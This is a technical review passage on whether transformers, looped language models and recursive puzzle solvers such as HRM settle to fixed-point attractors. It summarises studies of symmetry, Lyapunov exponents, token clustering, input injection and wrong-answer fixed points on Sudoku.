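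Model design may also affect the score. All the decoders that score below 0.05 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys, while the other decoders score between 0.07 and 0.19. To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the design, Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer BERT as an encoder and as a decoder. Both versions started with scores near zero. The encoder became steadily more symmetric, especially in its late layers, while the decoder stayed almost non-symmetric and developed strong antisymmetric parts in its middle layers.

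They also started some encoders with exactly symmetric score matrices, which usually helped. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs, and a 12-layer model in 20% fewer, but on a smaller dataset of online comments the 12-layer model gained nothing. Training then made the matrices less symmetric, though still more symmetric than those that started random. So even in encoders, where symmetry is useful, training moves the weights away from the exact symmetry that an energy function requires.

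These scores also cover only half of that condition, which requires the value matrix to match the score matrix too. Saponati and colleagues did not measure value matrices. A network that fails the condition may still settle, since a weak antisymmetric part need not prevent convergence. Whether it does depends on how its states move.

### What normalisation does to small differences

Tomihari and Karakida studied this motion through the Jacobian. Their main network, iterative self-attention, repeats one attention layer with eight heads. With X for all the token vectors and C for the encoded input, each repetition computes

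X_new = normalise(X + η(C + attention(X))),

where η is the step size. The normalisation divides each token's vector by its length and multiplies every component by a learned scale. They also studied AKOrN, a related network that splits each token into short vectors, called oscillators, and adds a learned rotation to each one.

Normalisation limits how much one repetition can magnify a small change. If every token's vector has length at least R before the division, and γ is the largest learned scale, the magnification is at most

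(γ/R)(1 + η × the largest magnification by attention alone).

The longer the vectors, the more normalisation shrinks the differences between them. The known bound on magnification by attention alone grows with the number of tokens. In an untrained attention layer, however, the measured magnification after normalisation stayed roughly constant as the text got longer, so the bound overstates the growth in this case.

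Normalisation also limits the growth caused by rotation. Without it, the state in the earlier example, which turns by 45° at each step, grows because the eigenvalues of I + Ω are 1 + i and 1 − i, which have magnitude √2. Tomihari and Karakida prove that no eigenvalue of the normalised step has magnitude greater than 1 if all the rotations in the system have the same speed.

But eigenvalues below 1 show that a state will settle only if they are measured at a fixed point. In this example, the normalised step has eigenvalues 0 and about 0.71 everywhere on the circle, yet the state moves around the circle forever. The Lyapunov exponent describes this motion better. Two nearby states on the circle move together and stay the same distance apart, so the exponent along the circle is zero.

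In a Sudoku network, the eigenvalues were much smaller with normalisation than without it. The comparison is flawed because the network with normalisation was fully trained, while the one without it was too unstable to train for more than one pass through the data.

### Why the best looped networks did not settle

As reported earlier, the networks that solved Sudoku best had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about 0.1. Over the 16 repetitions used in training, an exponent of 0.1 multiplies a small difference by about 5, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would multiply it by about 0.0003.

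This suggests why strong convergence might hurt. Solving a hard Sudoku takes many deductions that build on earlier ones, and a network that quickly erases differences between states may lose partial results before it can use them. Tomihari and Karakida argue more generally that signals can travel for a long time without exploding or vanishing when the exponent is near zero. But convergence doesn't have to erase the puzzle, because the network adds the encoded input again at every repetition. A convergent network could have a different fixed point for each puzzle, and that point could be the solution.

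Tomihari and Karakida tested the link by varying the step size, the input scale and the size of the value weights, and plotting accuracy against the exponent. Only networks with normalisation reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered around zero. The symmetric, energy-based networks in the plot were trained for only one pass through the data, so their lower accuracy may reflect too little training rather than convergence.

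Two other experiments partly avoid that problem. The network did best with eight attention heads, and with only one or two it had a lower average exponent and solved few puzzles. Strengthening the penalty described earlier, which favours the conditions for an energy, lowered both the average exponent and the accuracy. But fewer heads and a stronger penalty also make a network less flexible in other ways, so a higher exponent may accompany good performance without causing it. The exponents come from 16 repetitions on one randomly chosen example.

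A much longer run shows more directly that the state does not settle. Tomihari and Karakida ran iterative self-attention for 128 repetitions, added a little random noise, and followed the original and disturbed states for another 10,000 repetitions. The distance between the two states grew exponentially at first, and individual components of the state jumped rapidly between two ranges of values. This network fails the earlier criterion for a point attractor because a small disturbance does not die out. The states may still stay within a bounded chaotic attractor, since normalisation limits their length.

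Running the network for more than 16 repetitions improved its accuracy on puzzles harder than those in training. The harder puzzles had 17 to 34 given digits, while the training puzzles had 31 to 42. An answer stays the same as long as the output layer gives the same digit the highest score in each cell, even if the hidden state is still changing. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state has reached a fixed point.

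AKOrN's inventors noticed that a quantity resembling an energy usually fell as the model repeated its update, and that predictions with lower values were better. This pseudo-energy is minus the inner product between the current state and the sum of the encoded input and the attention output, so it falls as that sum points more strongly in the state's direction. Tomihari and Karakida found that the state moved towards the directions that attention amplifies most, and that the top 2% of these directions came to hold nearly 40% of the state's squared length. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by one matrix also moves it towards the directions the matrix amplifies most, so the pseudo-energy can fall without any landscape of separate memories.

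The results were similar on CIFAR-10 images. On a small set of English text, a version of iterative self-attention with 96 million parameters had a largest exponent of about 0.2 and a validation loss of 5.67, against 5.58 for GPT-2. This comparison favors the looped network because GPT-2 had badly overfitted, with a training loss of 1.49. The study is good evidence that attention can compute well without settling, but its looped networks have no MLPs, so it does not show whether a full language model settles.

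### Token clusters and the energy that should rise

The particle model of Geshkovski and colleagues predicts that tokens form clusters, pause, and then merge, while the interaction energy H rises throughout. The forum post *Part 1*, which opens a series on metastable token clusters, tests these predictions on seven pretrained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base, ALBERT-base and ALBERT-xlarge. It runs ALBERT's single shared layer at least 48 times. At each layer, it scales every token's vector to length 1 and compares all pairs.

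Its main measure of clustering is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) On ordinary English prompts, this share rose with depth in every model. It reached almost 1 in ALBERT-base and 0.87 to 0.97 in the smallest GPT-2, but stayed below 0.30 in ALBERT-xlarge even after 48 repetitions.

A clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters in advance also found groups that lasted for several layers and then merged. For a Wikipedia paragraph in ALBERT-base, it tracked about 287 clusters and found 57 mergers. The clusters lasted about five repetitions on average and up to 27. The general pattern agrees with the particle model, but it can also arise in less interesting ways.

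High cosines can come from a component that all the tokens share. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a common vector of length 4 and an individual vector of length 1, and the common and individual vectors are all at right angles to one another. Every pair of tokens then has a cosine of 16/17, or about 0.94, and counts as clustered. Subtracting the common vector would not change the distances between tokens. The post subtracts the average when it compares one layer with the next, but not when it counts close pairs.

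Pauses can also occur simply because each layer's update is small relative to the residual stream. If the vectors in the stream have length 100 and each layer adds a vector of length 5, consecutive layers will look alike whatever they compute. Before calling such a pause metastable in the dynamical sense, one would want to check that a token pushed slightly out of its cluster returns to it.

The post uses ALBERT-base with random weights to test whether clustering is learned, but it reports the result inconsistently. Its opening says the untrained network did not cluster, while its conclusion lists this result as still pending. The claim that training produces the clusters therefore has no clear support yet. The measurements of how slowly clusters merge compared with how quickly they form are also provisional, because the post withdrew its original ratio and had not yet calculated the replacement.

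The result for energy is clearer. H rose overall from the first layer to the last in each network, but it fell at one or more layers in every model and on every prompt. To exclude rounding errors, the post counts a fall only if it exceeds 0.1% of the current value, although not every setting had been rerun with this rule. A fall in H means that some pairs of tokens moved apart, which attraction alone cannot cause. So trained transformers do not follow the simplest particle model exactly, even where their tokens cluster as it predicts.

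The post suggests that the value matrix may cause the repulsion, since its negative eigenvalues can push tokens apart. But each measured step also includes an MLP, which the particle model leaves out. Measuring H between the attention and MLP parts of each layer would show which of them lowers it. The falls in H also rule out only this energy. On any finite path that never repeats a state, some function of the state falls at every step, such as the negative of the layer number, so a measurement can only reject an energy specified in advance.

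In the particle model, tokens collapse faster in higher dimensions, yet those in ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapsed much more slowly than those in ALBERT-base, with 768. *Part 1* concludes that the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix sets the speed, and estimates from an eigenvalue of 1.278 that ALBERT-xlarge would need about 75 repetitions. But the formula it gives, log 0.9 divided by log 1.278, equals about −0.43, not 75. The comparison shows that a theorem about identity matrices does not reliably predict the relative speeds of two networks with different learned weights, but it does not establish what determines those speeds.

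### Do prompts on one topic share an attractor?

A cluster of tokens within one prompt has no direct link to an answer. Clusters of whole prompts would be closer to what people mean by attractors when they talk about stored facts or ideas. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) argue that prompts about the same concept converge on a region of hidden states specific to that concept. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars, formed four separate groups at layer 24, although the prompts shared almost no keywords.

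Their criterion for convergence is that the average distance between the hidden states of all pairs of prompts about a concept must be much smaller at some later layer than at the start. This is stricter than a plot of clusters, because adding the same vector to every state would raise their cosines but leave their distances unchanged. However, the criterion does not compare a concept with other concepts, so a network that compressed its states in general could also meet it. In such a network, prompts about Narnia and Star Wars would approach one another just as quickly as prompts about Narnia alone.

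Chytas and Singh interpret the convergence through iterated function systems, which repeatedly apply one or more contractive maps. A contractive map brings every pair of points closer together, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point. For each concept, they fit one map, Mv + t, and a number of repetitions that together carry the starting states to the observed later ones, where M is a fitted matrix, not the score matrix. Because they require M to be contractive, the fitted map has an attracting fixed point whether or not the network has one. A good fit is also easy to obtain, since hidden states in this model have 4,096 components and one such map can send a few dozen points to almost any targets that are close enough together.

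The model also behaves differently from the fitted map after the concept layer. The groups were clearest at layer 24 for fictional worlds, layer 19 for programming languages, layer 18 for works of literature and layer 27 for natural languages. A state at an attractor of a fixed rule would stay there, but these states pass through a region, and the remaining layers turn them into different next tokens.

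The groups also contain smaller groups. In a set of arithmetic prompts, they divided first by the number of digits, then into addition and subtraction, and then by the number to be added or subtracted. Chytas and Singh compare this nesting to a fractal, which some iterated function systems produce. But an ordinary encoding of several features would look the same, with the feature that takes up the most space separating the largest groups. If the states had converged on one point per concept, the finer distinctions would have disappeared.

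The practical results are good, and they don't depend on the attractor interpretation. In one application, Chytas and Singh make a model refuse to discuss certain people. They average the layer-24 states of prompts about a person, and replace the model's response with a fixed refusal if its state is too similar to that average. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. The table compares their method with ECO, which needs training. Utility (higher is better) measures how well the model still answers other questions, and overlap (lower is better) measures how much of the unwanted text it still produces.

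| Authors to forget | No intervention: utility / overlap | Chytas and Singh: utility / overlap | ECO: utility / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 0.48 | 62.57 / 3.32 |
| 5% | 62.67 / 97.67 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 62.57 / 7.62 |
| 10% | 62.67 / 97.67 | 61.34 / 19.54 | 62.35 / 6.94 |

Chytas and Singh's method outperforms ECO with the fewest authors and does worse than ECO with more, but it needs no training and no examples of what the model should remember. It works as a topic detector, which requires only that prompts about the same author have similar states. When they passed the average state for a fictional world through the model's output matrix, the top tokens included related words that were missing from the prompts, such as "Auckland" for *The Lord of the Rings*. This is further evidence that the average encodes the topic, but it is equally consistent with shared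 encoding and attraction.

One could distinguish attraction from shared encoding by pushing the state of a Narnia prompt at layer 12 in a random direction and measuring its distance from the undisturbed run at each later layer. Attraction predicts that the distance shrinks for pushes in many directions, including ones that differences in wording never produce. Shared encoding predicts only that the model discards differences that don't matter for the topic. The experiment would also have to change the earlier tokens, to rule out a recovery that comes from the prompt.

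*Transformer Dynamics*, a 2025 study, comes closer to such a test because it perturbs the residual stream of an ordinary transformer. But it reports attractor-like behaviour only in a low-dimensional version of the stream, so a state that returns there may remain displaced in the other dimensions. The behaviour also appears in the lower layers, so later layers could still change the answer.

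## Do looped language models settle to fixed points?

Looped language models allow a more direct test for fixed points than ordinary transformers do, because an experimenter can keep repeating the shared block and check whether the hidden state stops changing. In several of these models, it stops changing for almost every token. But whether a model settles depends on its design and training, and a settled state can still give a wrong answer.

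### The parts of a looped model

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a common design, which follows Huginn, a model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. The first layers, known as the prelude, run once and turn the input into a vector e for each token. A core block then runs repeatedly on a separate state s, which starts as random noise. Before each repetition, the model joins e and s into a vector of twice the usual length, and a learned matrix W shortens it again:

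s_new = core(W[e, s]).

The last layers, known as the coda, run once and turn the final state into next-token scores.

Supplying e again at every repetition, called input injection or recall, keeps the state from drifting away from the question. Starting from noise rather than e makes the core less likely to memorise how many times it will run, and pushes it towards a fixed point that depends on the input.

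Some looped models lack several of these parts. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with different designs. One of them, retrofitted Llama, was made by turning some layers of an ordinary language model into a loop.

| Model | Parameters | Layers before, in and after the loop | Repetitions in training | Input injection |
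|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes |

### Three of the four models settle

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 repetitions on 256 problems from GSM8K and took the last state as an approximate fixed point. They then measured the distance from each earlier state to that point. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

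The distance to the 128th state has to reach zero at repetition 128 in any model, so the useful measure is how early it becomes small. The size of the individual steps would be a worse measure, because Ouro's steps also shrink to a low level although its state never settles. For example, if a state moves in one direction in steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 128th step is shorter than 0.01, but the state still travels about 2.7 units between the 8th repetition and the 128th, and would eventually travel any distance.

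Ouro trains with only four repetitions, so this test runs it far outside its normal range. But Parcae trains with about eight and still settles, so a small number of training repetitions is not enough to explain the drift.

To process a token, a looped model uses the keys and values of earlier tokens, and it normally stores a separate set for every repetition. If the states have settled, the model should be able to use the last repetition's set for all of them. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that this shortcut barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. They also found that Huginn's tokens converge at different depths, with later tokens sometimes converging before earlier ones. They counted a token as converged once every further repetition changed its state by less than 2%, a criterion that a slowly drifting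 state could also meet.

Huang and colleagues also trained models with five repetitions and then ran them for 64. The extra repetitions raised perplexity by more than 25% when training had backpropagated errors through all five repetitions, but by at most 2% when it had backpropagated them through only the last two. Perplexity only indirectly measures whether a state has settled, but the difference suggests that the training method can matter as much as the architecture.

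### A fixed point for every layer

A block can have a fixed point even if each of its layers changes the state. Suppose a block has two layers that act on a single number. The first halves the number and adds 1, and the second halves the result. Starting from 2/3, the first layer gives 4/3 and the second returns it to 2/3. The number is therefore 2/3 after every repetition of the block, but 4/3 between the two layers. Any other starting number converges to the same cycle, because each repetition divides its distance from 2/3 by four.

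Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the whole block returns a state to itself, the state after each layer inside the block is also the same in every repetition. Each layer thus has its own fixed point, and the state cycles through these points. The attention weights settle too, because each layer applies the same matrices to almost the same vectors every time.

This limits what an energy function could describe. If each layer counts as one step, the settled state moves around a cycle, so no function of the state can decrease at every step. This objection does not apply if a step is one complete repetition of the layers, because the state then stays at a fixed point.

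### Why injection makes settling easier

Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer looped models with random weights to separate the effect of design from that of training. Every design was unstable without input injection, and adding it made most of them settle, but the arrangement of normalisation layers used in Ouro remained unstable. One of the unstable designs appeared to settle when they compared only the directions of its vectors, because its residual stream was growing without limit and each new addition hardly changed the direction.

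The update can be written as

x_new = Ax + Be + R(x, e),

where A and B are fixed matrices and R contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1, so the linear part never shrinks a difference between two states. Injection replaces the identity with a learned matrix. With standard random initial values, its spectral radius is below 1 when the vectors are long.

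Training did not push the radius above 1 in the models that Blayney and colleagues measured. It was 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models and 0.24 in Huginn. But they warn that the formula does not hold for Huginn, because Huginn normalises its residual stream. Its low value is therefore not good evidence that the model is stable.

Even where the formula holds, the radius of A describes only the linear part. If A multiplies a small difference by 0.5 and R adds another 0.7 times the difference, the difference grows by 20% at every repetition. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, reports trained networks whose linear part had a spectral radius of 0.90 by design, yet the largest relevant eigenvalue of the full Jacobian could still reach or cross 1 when the input changed.

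A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ in small versions of Parcae and trained them with at most 16 repetitions. When they ran the models for more repetitions, perplexity stayed steady at ρ = 0.25, but at ρ = 1 the residual stream kept growing and perplexity rose.

### A useful fixed point depends on the question

A model that always settles is easy to build, but its fixed point must depend on the input if it is to give different answers to different questions. The rule z_new = 0.5z + 1 converges to 2 from any starting number, whatever the question. Replacing the 1 with the input x gives z_new = 0.5z + x, which converges to 2x from any starting number.

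Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that a useful looped model needs both properties, and that it should also be stable across a broad range of weights so that training can find stable solutions. Without injection, the input affects only the starting state. Labovich proves that, for almost all weights, such a network's fixed points are isolated, so the input can only select one from a predetermined list.

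This suits Hopfield's network, where the right answer is one of the stored patterns, but it seriously restricts a network that has to compute something new. The selection is also hard to learn. Once the state converges, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions, leaving almost no training signal about how to change the result.

With injection, the fixed point x* can move smoothly with the input x₀. If f is the update rule and J is its Jacobian at the fixed point, with a spectral radius below 1, then

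dx*/dx₀ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x₀.

In the example, J is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the formula gives 2, as it should.

Labovich tested these ideas on single-layer looped models for chess, Sudoku and running sums of bits. The running-sum models were trained on 32 bits and tested on 512. Those without injection got none of the longer problems right in any configuration, while the best models with injection reached ceiling accuracy. Normalising the output of each repetition also raised the best score on hard problems, by 13 percentage points for Sudoku and 4.5 for chess. Labovich regards the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They are also local, so they do not determine how large a basin is or whether the model's starting state lies in it.

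Injection also gives each question its own update rule, which may have only one attractor. A persistent error in a looped model therefore does not imply that the rule has separate basins for the right and wrong answers.

### States that keep moving

Geiping and colleagues had noticed that Huginn's state circles for some tokens and drifts slowly in one direction for others. They called the circular paths orbits and the drifting ones sliders. Blayney and colleagues checked every token of the GSM8K test set and found orbits, sliders or other unsettled motion in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens. A long system prompt that gave the model a persona raised this share to 0.14%, and raised the share of problems with at least one such token from 0.76% to 2.81%. With padding of the same length, the share of tokens was only 0.05%, so prompt length does not fully explain the increase. In retrofitted Llama,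 the share of tokens rounded to zero.

Blayney and colleagues caution that the exact figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye. Their rule counts a token as settled if at least 90% of its earlier states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final one. An orbit that stays within about 18° of its last state would count as a fixed point, so the true share of moving states could be higher than reported.

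Much smaller networks show that accuracy does not reveal this kind of motion. Kim trained looped networks with 16-dimensional states to output whether a number was positive or negative, and to keep that output after the number disappeared. All fifteen networks in the main set were correct on every test. Kim then followed the fixed point for one output while strengthening the evidence against it. Ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights behaved as follows:

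- In five, the fixed point vanished once the evidence passed a threshold.
- In one, it stopped attracting nearby states, which then circled at about 42 repetitions per turn.
- In one, it survived throughout the tested range.
- Three had only one stable state.

When a fixed point vanishes, a state that was there leaves slowly. If the evidence is ε above the threshold at which the point vanishes, the time to leave is proportional to 1/√ε, so cutting the excess to a quarter doubles the time. This formula predicted the times in seven networks to within a few per cent. A wrong answer that persists through many extra repetitions may therefore come from a state that is still near where a fixed point used to be, and it may disappear if the model runs for long enough.

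Some motion in a looped model's state helps it reach an answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied looped networks that solve puzzles, including FPRM, which stops when its state has nearly stopped changing. Close to a solution, a slowly fading oscillation delayed settling in the rest of FPRM's state. Removing the oscillation at that stage made the state settle sooner without changing the answer, but continuously suppressing it from before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy.

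They then built QRR, a network whose output does not change when a token's vector rotates in a particular way. Its stopping test ignores these rotations. On hard Sudoku puzzles, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. A test for fixed points in the raw state would wrongly count such a network as unfinished while its vectors were still rotating.

### What a settled state hides

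Once a state has reached a fixed point, skipping a repetition changes nothing, and the Jacobian is the same at every later repetition. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true however the model reached that state. Measurements taken after convergence therefore cannot distinguish a model that retrieved its answer from one that worked it out step by step. In an experiment on 50 small looped networks, skipping a single repetition never changed a correct answer, even though the networks' accuracy on inputs longer than those in training ranged from 0% to 100%.

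Zhang and colleagues instead recorded the repetition at which each part of the answer reached its final value. In one task, the network received a sequence of shuffles of four objects and had to give their combined effect after each shuffle. The correct part of the answer grew from left to right at a steady speed. Networks trained with one repetition per shuffle solved one more position at each repetition, while those trained with half as many repetitions solved about two and those trained with a quarter as many solved about four. When the researchers altered the state at one position partway through, the disruption spread to later positions at the same speed. This is good evidence that these networks calculate in order before they settle.

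More repetitions sometimes reduced accuracy. For one group of networks, accuracy on sequences of 32 shuffles rose from 38% after 4 repetitions to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48. So a network can give the right answer for a while without having reached a fixed point.

These networks are far smaller than Huginn, which may not calculate in the same way. But they show that convergence is not evidence of memory retrieval, because a network carrying out a calculation can end at a fixed point, just as a Hopfield network recalling a pattern can.

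### Solving for the fixed point directly

If a model's state will settle to a fixed point, a numerical solver can find that point instead of the model running a set number of repetitions. Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced this idea in 2019 with deep equilibrium models, which solve for a state that satisfies z* = F(z*, x) and train on that state. The formula for dx*/dx₀ above, with the weights in place of the input, shows how a small change in the weights moves the fixed point, so training does not need to store the intermediate states.

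Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, developed this approach into what they call Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first produces a guess y₀ at the output vector. A smaller network then refines it,

y_new = T(y, y₀),

until the relative change falls below a tolerance or the solver reaches its step limit. The solver combines several recent states to reach the endpoint faster than plain repetition would.

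The exact training gradient contains (I − J)⁻¹, which is computationally demanding to apply. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad replace it with the identity matrix for their language models, which traces each error back through a single refinement. For example, the rule z_new = 0.5z + bx settles at 2bx, so the exact derivative with respect to b is 2x. The approximation gives x, which has the right direction but half the size. In a 60-million-parameter model, the exact gradient lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 but needed 4.8 times as much memory.

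The larger models did better than ordinary transformers and versions of Parcae with the same number of parameters. The table gives perplexity on held-out web text.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

Training the Attractor Models took 25–31% less computation than training Parcae. The largest Attractor Model performed nearly as well as an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters that was trained on twice as much text. The transformer had slightly better perplexity on web text (11.95) but a worse score on Lambada, a test of predicting words from long passages (17.26 against 15.21, where lower is better).

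Another experiment supports Labovich's point about the input. When the 60-million-parameter model used the guess y₀ only as a starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged within the step limit. Adding y₀ at every refinement raised the share to 99.7% and lowered perplexity from 51.92 to 34.05.

A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of hard mazes after training on about 1,000 examples of each. A 7-million-parameter version solved 54.3% and 46.7%, while TRM, an earlier looped network of the same size, solved 74.7% and 85.3%. But TRM failed completely when enlarged to 27 million parameters.

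These results only weakly support the idea that a model's state falls into a basin as it answers. After training, the language models perform best with a single refinement, and the largest does about as well with none. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad conclude that the backbone learns to produce a guess already close to the fixed point. The fixed point therefore shapes what the model learns, but the state moves little when the model answers.

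A solver can also find a fixed point that repels nearby states. For example, the rule z_new = 2z − 1 has a fixed point at 1, which a solver finds easily, but applying the rule repeatedly moves any other starting number away from 1.

### Settled and wrong

Failing to settle can reduce a looped model's accuracy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.2% with four repetitions to 58.2% with eight. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics with a varying number of repetitions and a penalty on an estimate of the full Jacobian's spectral radius. The resulting model scored 82.0% with four repetitions and 74.5% with eight, compared with 80.1% and 60.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

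But the same researchers trained small looped networks to add four-digit numbers, and some of these settled while their accuracy fell. These networks normalised the whole residual stream, which kept the state bounded. Adding a coda made their end states more compact but did not improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained such a network with their penalty and a varying number of repetitions, it also settled, and its accuracy stayed at 100% however long it ran. Since the inaccurate networks converged too, convergence cannot be what made the answers right.

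None of these addition networks had input injection. The ones that failed may have lost information about the question as they settled, as one would expect from Labovich's analysis. The successful network also fits that analysis, because it outputs one digit at a time and may only need to select among a few end states.

Stopping rules based on convergence can also stop at wrong answers. In Park and Rusch's tests, FPRM stopped on every hard Sudoku, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. Those wrong answers may not have been attractors, because FPRM reduces its step size to damp oscillations, and this can also halt the state at a point that isn't an attractor.

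## Wrong answers as fixed points in recursive puzzle solvers

Small networks that solve logic puzzles by repeating one update are a good way to test whether a wrong answer can be an attractor. The puzzle and the update rule stay fixed while the state changes, the network writes no text that could commit it to an earlier mistake, and the answer is easy to check. Some of these networks get stuck at stable wrong answers, but in the largest sample of lasting failures described below, most of the states never stopped changing.

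### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. HRM converts a puzzle into an input x and starts its hidden state z at the same value every time. A group of transformer layers, called a segment, then updates the state up to 16 times:

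z_new = F(z, x).

An output layer can produce a completed grid from the state after any segment, and a small extra output, the halting head, determines whether to stop. Within a segment, one module updates more often than another. This structure gives the model its name, but later studies found that it contributes little to performance.

Most of the experiments use Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is correct. After training on variations of only 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles, while three large language models from early 2025 solved none.

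HRM's training method relies on fixed points. After each segment, it uses the identity-matrix shortcut described in the previous section, which is justified by assuming that the state stops changing once it encodes the right answer.

### A plateau, then a sudden solution

On an individual puzzle, HRM's error quickly drops to a fairly low value and stays there for many segments. On some puzzles it then falls to zero almost at once, and on others it never does. Because these drops happen at different times, the error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, as if the model were gradually refining its answer.

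Ren and Liu projected the hidden states onto their first two principal components, the two directions in which the states vary most, and sorted the runs by eye into four kinds.

| Kind of run | Path of the hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution within a few segments and stays | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | Right |
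| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at one point | Wrong |

An attractor account of wrong answers predicts non-trivial failures. Ren and Liu also describe the points where non-trivial successes linger as misleading attractors, but these points are at most metastable, because HRM is deterministic and its state eventually leaves them. Ren and Liu do not report how many failures settle and how many wander.

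### Restarting the model near two rival states

To see what states compete with the right answer, Ren and Liu took a puzzle on which HRM had stayed near a wrong state for a while before finding the solution. They restarted the model from many points on the plane of the two principal components and recorded how its state moved from each.

The first update moved the state towards whichever of the two points was closer, and a clear line separated the two regions. When HRM started closer to the right state, it reached the solution in one or two segments. Otherwise, it got stuck at the wrong state for a widely varying number of segments, sometimes permanently.

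This is good evidence that the right state attracts nearby states. The evidence that the wrong state does the same is weaker, because some runs that started near it eventually escaped. A saddle point, which attracts states from most directions and repels them along a few, could produce a similar map. The map also shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, so a state that looks stationary on it could be moving in other directions. Ren and Liu say such rivalry is ubiquitous among non-trivial successes, but they present a detailed map for only one Sudoku.

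### Counting conflicts

Ren and Liu suggest that the wrong states are local minima of an energy that counts violations of the Sudoku rules. For every row, column and box u, and every digit d, it adds the number of copies beyond the first:

E = Σᵤ Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1).

A smaller Sudoku, with digits 1 to 4 and 2 × 2 boxes, shows how this can create a barrier. Suppose the correct rows are 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, but the network's answer swaps the first two digits of the top row.

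| Top row | Repeated digits | E |
|---|---|---|
| 2134 (wrong) | 2 in the first column, 1 in the second column | 2 |
| 1134 (half corrected) | 1 in the top row, the top-left box and the second column | 3 |
| 1234 (right) | None | 0 |

Correcting the swap one cell at a time makes the grid worse before it gets better. In the puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped, E also rose slightly along the straight line from the wrong state to the right one, then dropped to zero.

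They warn that it is too early to conclude that HRM minimises this energy. They mapped E over a plane but did not show that it falls at every segment, as an energy function must. HRM can also change many cells at once, so a barrier to single-cell changes may not stop it. And since training rewards grids that are close to the solution, HRM's wrong grids would probably contain few conflicts even if the network did nothing like a search for low E.

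The count also ignores the puzzle's clues, which these networks can overwrite. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler relative of HRM. The state had practically stopped moving, and its grid obeyed every row, column and box rule, so its energy was zero, the lowest possible value. The answer was still wrong because the model had changed one of the clues.

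### Right answers that do not last

HRM can also move away from a right answer. Ren and Liu erased a single row or a single cell from completed Sudokus. HRM often found the right answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes it never solved a grid with one empty cell. It remained stable on such easy puzzles only about 75% of the time, whereas on the hard test puzzles it kept the right answer once it had found it.

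The two results are compatible because the puzzle is part of the update rule, so a right answer can be a fixed point for one puzzle and not for another. Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so rarely trained the network to leave a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

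### Ways out of a wrong state

Ren and Liu first tried to move the model away from wrong fixed points by adding random vectors to its hidden state. This solved some puzzles the model had failed but gave no reliable gain, which they attribute to arbitrary changes disrupting the state's structure. They then varied the puzzle and the model's weights instead.

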